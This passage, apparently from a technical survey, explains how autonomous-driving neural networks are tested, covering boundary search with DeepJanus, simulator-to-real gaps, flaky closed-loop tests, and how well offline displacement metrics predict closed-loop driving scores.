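A steering angle has no decision boundary, but online testing also lets a test generator look for one in the car's behaviour, because the car either stays in its lane or leaves it. The car's position therefore provides a test oracle, so nobody has to label steering angles.

DeepJanus, the test generator that served as a comparison for DeepMetis, searches for this boundary. It looks for pairs of very similar roads such that the car stays in its lane on one and leaves it on the other. It represents each road as a short list of points joined by a smooth curve, and scores a drive by the remaining margin:

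margin = half the lane width − largest distance from the lane centre

The search works roughly as follows:

1. Generate pairs of nearly identical roads.
2. Drive every road in the simulator and calculate its margin.
3. Prefer pairs whose margins are close to zero, whose two roads are similar, and which differ from the pairs already found.
4. Move some of the points to create new roads, and repeat.

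Suppose the lane is 4 metres wide. On one road, the car strays at most 1.8 metres from the centre, so the margin is 0.2 metres. If moving one bend by half a metre makes the car stray 2.1 metres, the margin becomes −0.1 metres and the two roads form a pair on the boundary. The network is not good enough if such pairs include gentle bends that the car will meet in use, but it may be adequate for ordinary roads if they all include bends far sharper than those on any real road.

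DeepHyperion, described earlier, instead looks for the hardest road for each combination of features. Both tools have to exclude roads where no driver could stay in the lane, for example by setting a minimum radius for bends. Both also need many simulated drives. At 20 minutes a drive, 1,000 roads would take one computer about two weeks.

### Would the car fail on a real road?

A network may leave its lane in a simulator because the images look artificial, or stay in its lane because the simulator omits something difficult. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* examines this problem by comparing errors on real and simulated images. The researchers matched 92 of 100 simulated drives to parts of the real Udacity recording with similar steering angles. Each network's mean absolute error (MAE) on a simulated drive differed from its MAE on the matching real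 one by an average of 0.027 for Autumn, 0.023 for Komanda and 0.080 for Chauffeur.

The researchers accept these differences because they are below 0.1. But Chauffeur's MAE on the whole real test set was only 0.055, and moving to the simulator changed its error by more than that. Some of this network's online failures may therefore be due to the simulated images. Stocco and colleagues respond to the same objection by using a neural network to make the simulated images look real. In many cases, errors on the translated images were statistically indistinguishable from those on real ones.

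Similar errors on images do not guarantee similar driving. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale car with a simulation of the same car and track. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each environment, and all six resulting networks completed 50 laps without leaving the track. The distribution of steering angles did not differ significantly between the simulated and real cars, but the distribution of positions on the track did differ significantly, and the real car drove less smoothly. Possible causes include noisier images and the delay before the real wheels respond.

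Measuring the real car's position required another continuous-output network, which estimated it from the camera image. Its average error was 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide, but Stocco and colleagues measured this with the car standing still.

They then altered the images during the drive. One set of tests used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths. The other added a single adversarial perturbation to the images to push the car to one side. The table shows how many laps each network completed without leaving the track:

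| Network | Corruption, simulated (of 95) | Corruption, real (of 95) | Attack, simulated (of 12) | Attack, real (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 32 | 27 | 4 | 12 |
| Epoch | 18 | 23 | 0 | 2 |

The simulator understated the harm from corrupted images for two of the networks and overstated the harm from attacks on Chauffeur and Epoch. A tester therefore cannot correct simulator results with a single safety margin. With corrupted images, the cars also recovered less often in reality. Across the three networks, the car briefly left the track and returned in 45 simulated laps but only 15 real ones. Each environment had its own trained networks, so some of these differences may come from training instead of the simulator.

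A simulator is still useful for finding candidate failures cheaply and safely. Testers can then repeat the most important ones on a test track. They can also run a scenario in several simulators, as in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), and give more weight to failures that occur in all of them.

### Tests that pass and fail at random

A test is flaky if the same scenario sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In a closed loop, a tiny difference between runs can change the result. If an image reaches the network slightly late, the car turns slightly later, the next image is different, and the car may cross a lane limit that it stayed within on another run. Random traffic and variations in simulator timing can have the same effect.

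A single run is weak evidence when test results are flaky. If a car leaves its lane in 30% of runs, there is a 70% chance that it stays in its lane in one run and a 17% chance that it does so in all of five runs. After five runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 45%. After 50 such runs, it is about 6%.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues ran 50 laps without corruption and found no significant difference between the first 25 and the second 25. But they ran only one lap for each combination of network, environment and altered image. The totals in the table are more reliable than any single result because random variation partly averages out. The real car also drove worse when its battery voltage was low, which added another source of variation.

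The remedy is to repeat each important scenario and report how often it fails. This multiplies the testing time, so a tester might run every scenario once and repeat only those in which the car came close to the limit. A scenario that fails in 3 of 10 runs still violates a safety requirement, because a real car might also leave its lane on some drives.

### Planners that output trajectories

Offline tests of driving networks that output a trajectory usually measure its distance from the path a human drove, either averaged over all predicted positions (average displacement error) or at the last one (final displacement error). Both measures have the same basic weakness as steering errors on stored images, which is that the prediction does not affect what happens next.

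Aich and colleagues cite a study in which a simple planner with no camera input was competitive on an offline benchmark. If most recorded drives are uneventful, a planner that keeps its current speed and direction will often be close to what the human did.

*DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on recreated real traffic with a broader range of behaviour. AD-MLP, which relies on the car's own motion instead of images, had the largest displacement error and also drove worst. However, displacement error and driving performance did not rank the planners UniAD and VAD consistently, so displacement error could identify a very poor planner but not reliably order the better ones.

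Two studies give correlations between offline scores and a driving score that combines distance completed with penalties for violations:

| Study | Offline measure | Systems | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aich and colleagues | Best earlier measure | 82 variants of one planner | 0.61 |
| Aich and colleagues | Errors weighted by uncertainty | 82 variants of one planner | 0.69 |
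| *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) | NAVSIM, overall score | 8 planners | 0.90 |
| *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* | NAVSIM, progress | 8 planners | 0.83 |
| *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* | NAVSIM, collisions | 8 planners | 0.45 |

In the study by Aich and colleagues, final displacement error had a correlation between 0.56, the figure for the relative rule, and 0.61. Their uncertainty-weighted measure reached 0.80 when the uncertainty came from an ensemble instead of dropout. But when small physical vehicles drove along a pedestrian walkway, the plain average error in steering and throttle correlated more strongly with the driving score than the weighted version did.

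NAVSIM goes beyond displacement by moving the car along the predicted trajectory for a few seconds and checking for collisions, progress and comfort, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Its progress score has a correlation of 0.90 with Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. This is the highest correlation in the table, but it comes from only eight planners. The rough 95% confidence interval is 0.5 to 0.98 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions, so the apparent advantage of progress could be chance. When Aich and colleagues tested NAVSIM's score on their own 82 variants, it predicted driving less well than their weighted measure.

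The other vehicles' inability to react may explain why NAVSIM's collision score is a weak predictor. A recorded vehicle behind the car can drive into it where a real driver would brake. *iPad* (2025), which presents another planner, suggests this explanation for a similar result. Across 20 checkpoints from the planner's training, better offline collision scores went with worse closed-loop driving. Smaller displacement errors went with better driving, as expected.

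A low closed-loop score does not always mean dangerous driving, because the score can also penalize slow driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that very cautious planners do well in NAVSIM but lose points in Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time.

*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) provides the clearest recent evidence against using displacement error to evaluate planners. The study tested the planner VaVAM in HUGSIM, a simulator that recreates recorded drives. Planned trajectories were typically 1.2 metres from the human path in runs that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres from it in completed runs. Collisions may be more common in dense, slow traffic, where all trajectories are short and leave less room for displacement, so this result does not show that staying further from the human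 path is safer.

A second result avoids this problem because it compares the same drives before and after a change. The study's method shifted the planned trajectories by only centimetres relative to the human path. The closed-loop score rose by 16.5 points for VaVAM and 9.5 for UniAD, even though UniAD's average displacement error worsened slightly. A shift of a few centimetres can determine whether two cars touch while barely changing an average error of 1 or 2 metres.

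The study also checked where along the planned trajectories the car would overlap with another road user. This happened at 1.2% of the first predicted positions, 8.2% of those 2.5 seconds ahead and 3.5% of the last ones. Final displacement error measures only the last position, so it misses the part of the trajectory where overlaps were most frequent.

Displacement error also measures each trajectory separately, although the car follows each one only briefly before the planner replaces it. If successive trajectories alternate between 20 centimetres left and 20 centimetres right of the human path, each has a small error, but the controller may keep turning the wheel back and forth. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) therefore measures how abruptly steering and speed change, as well as collisions and distance completed.
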